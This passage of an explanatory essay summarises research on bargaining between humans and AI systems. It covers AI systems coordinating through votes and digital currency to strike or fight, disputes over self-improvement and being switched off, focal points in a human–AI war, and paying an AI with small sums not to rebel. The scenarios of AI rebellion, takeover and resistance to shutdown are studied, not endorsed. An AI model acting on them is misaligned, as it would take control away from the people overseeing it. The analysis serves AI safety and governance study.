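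The problem is worst when the groups overlap, because a deal that settles a dispute between classes may leave one between religions unsettled. AI has similar overlapping divisions. A treaty that gave the United States and China each half of the world's AI chips might satisfy both governments, but it would not satisfy an American company that got none of its country's half, or developers of open models in both countries who wanted to get more chips than the companies selling closed models.

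Governments can make agreement easier by preventing some of the fights. Suppose A and B are companies in the same country, and a court stops them from joining forces against C. In the three-party example, giving C 0.44 and the other two 0.28 each would then leave neither remaining pair with a reason to fight. But C gets much more than A or B because they can't join forces against it, and they might lobby together to change the law.

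The kind of prize also matters. Ray finds that if the prize is a public good, such as a state religion, small groups lose their special reason to fight, because each member of the winning group enjoys it in full however large the group is. A peaceful deal then exists under fairly general conditions, if money can compensate the losers. Unlike chips and profits, which are private goods that people can divide, the values that guide a shared AI are more like a public good. But some people might refuse any payment for giving up their values.

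### Bargaining with an AI system

One of the three parties could be an AI system. If it were about as strong as each of two rival governments, it could offer to help either one defeat the other. Goldstein's analysis treats humanity as a single side, but divisions among people would give an AI more opportunities.

The AI side need not be a single system or have a formal government. Goldstein suggests that many systems could coordinate through online votes, pool money in digital currencies and begin with a modest action such as a strike. They might fight a civil war inside a weak state before they were strong enough to challenge a powerful one.

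Goldstein gives several reasons why people and AI systems would struggle to agree on who would win a war. A model's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of its chance of winning. The fighting might be over data or control of parts of the internet, with few precedents to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm a machine. AI systems also behave unpredictably in new situations and can make decisions much faster than people.

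Both sides could be uncertain and still make similar estimates, but Goldstein doubts that they would. The two sides may reason differently from the same evidence, and bluffing works better when strength is hard to measure. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and someone who thinks people are certain to win will see no reason to offer an AI system anything.

The balance of power could also shift toward AI systems unusually fast. Developers can often make models more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems can help build better ones. People would then be the declining side, with a reason to attack early.

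The most obvious things to bargain over would change the balance of power. An AI would become stronger if it were allowed to improve itself and weaker if people could switch it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI. But by the earlier reasoning about concessions that strengthen a rival, a small enough shift need not lead to war.

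### Where would the fighting stop?

If a war began, it could be unusually hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often stop at focal points, which are obvious limits such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Each side can expect the other to recognize the same limit without discussing it.

Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and a focal point can provide that confidence.

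Many familiar focal points depend on both sides having similar things to protect. One country may spare another's civilians partly to protect its own, but there may be no clear difference between civilian and military AI systems. An AI might have no territory or cities, and its data centers might be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people.

Goldstein proposes giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing "price lists" that match each human city with a cluster of AI computers. Other proposals include better tests of military capabilities, limits on how fast AI improves, and property and contract rights that would let people and AI systems trade.

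Some of these remedies conflict. A territory would give both sides a recognizable border but also give AI systems a base where they could organize. Goldstein separately suggests making it harder for them to act together, for example by building them with very different designs. Limits on improvement avoid this conflict, but rival companies and governments would all have to accept them.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

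Goldstein's remedies mostly change the circumstances in which an AI bargains. Forethought would train the AI to have the diminishing returns to resources described earlier, then pay it to cooperate.

A risk-neutral AI with even odds of taking over would demand half the universe in exchange for cooperating. With the same odds, an AI with the utility function Forethought recommends, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent chance that people would pay. Forethought calculates that this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI values future payments 10 percent less each year.

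The price depends on both probabilities. The table applies the same formula to other cases, assuming that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed if the AI is 51% sure of getting it | Payment needed if the AI is 95% sure of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $11 |
| 50% | $394 | $75 |
| 90% | No amount is enough | $294 |

The AI must consider payment more likely than a successful rebellion. If it does not, no offer is large enough.

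The scheme would ease two problems that make bargaining fail. In the earlier model of hidden costs, A risked a fight because a safe offer would have meant giving up a lot. Here people could offer a thousand times the amount they thought necessary, in case they had misjudged the AI's strength or its attitude to risk. Small payments are also much more credible than a promise of half the universe, because people would gain little by breaking their promise and could build a long record of paying.

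An AI might still doubt the offer, because people control almost everything it sees and developers may test it with fake offers. Forethought suggests a communication channel that never carries false offers, a charitable trust to pay AI systems, or a legal right for them to own property and make contracts. The last proposal resembles Goldstein's idea of encouraging trade.

If each running copy of a model cares only about its own income, people have to pay every copy. Forethought thinks people could easily afford this at 10 cents a day per copy.

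The AI could also be too cautious. Forethought compares a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 with a 51 percent chance of earning $394. An AI with the recommended curve would try to earn the $394, but one whose curve flattened much faster would try to steal the $10. A very cautious AI might also disobey useful instructions because it saw a tiny risk of disaster. Forethought therefore advises against giving such an AI the sole aim of maximizing human welfare.

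Outsiders would have trouble bribing an AI that cared more about how likely it was to be paid than about how much. If it thought its developer was 51 percent likely to pay it $394, it would turn down an offer of the whole universe from someone it thought was only 50 percent likely to deliver. An AI might also spend its wages on preparing a rebellion, but Forethought thinks such small sums would add little to the power that AI systems are likely to have anyway.

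Payment does not solve the problem of shifting power. As an AI grows stronger, its chance of a successful rebellion may exceed its confidence in being paid, and the deal then fails. Forethought accepts that this could happen with extremely powerful systems. It proposes paying earlier, weaker systems to reveal any goals that conflict with those of their developers and to help make later systems safe. Goldstein's limits on AI improvement would give the earlier systems more time to do that work.

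The proposal also depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to a real opportunity to take control. The experiments described earlier made models more cautious in hypothetical choices, but Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation. They also ask whether people should be comfortable creating such agents. An AI trained to accept 10 cents a day is much cheaper to bargain with, but Forethought suggests paying more, partly because future AI systems may have interests that matter morally.
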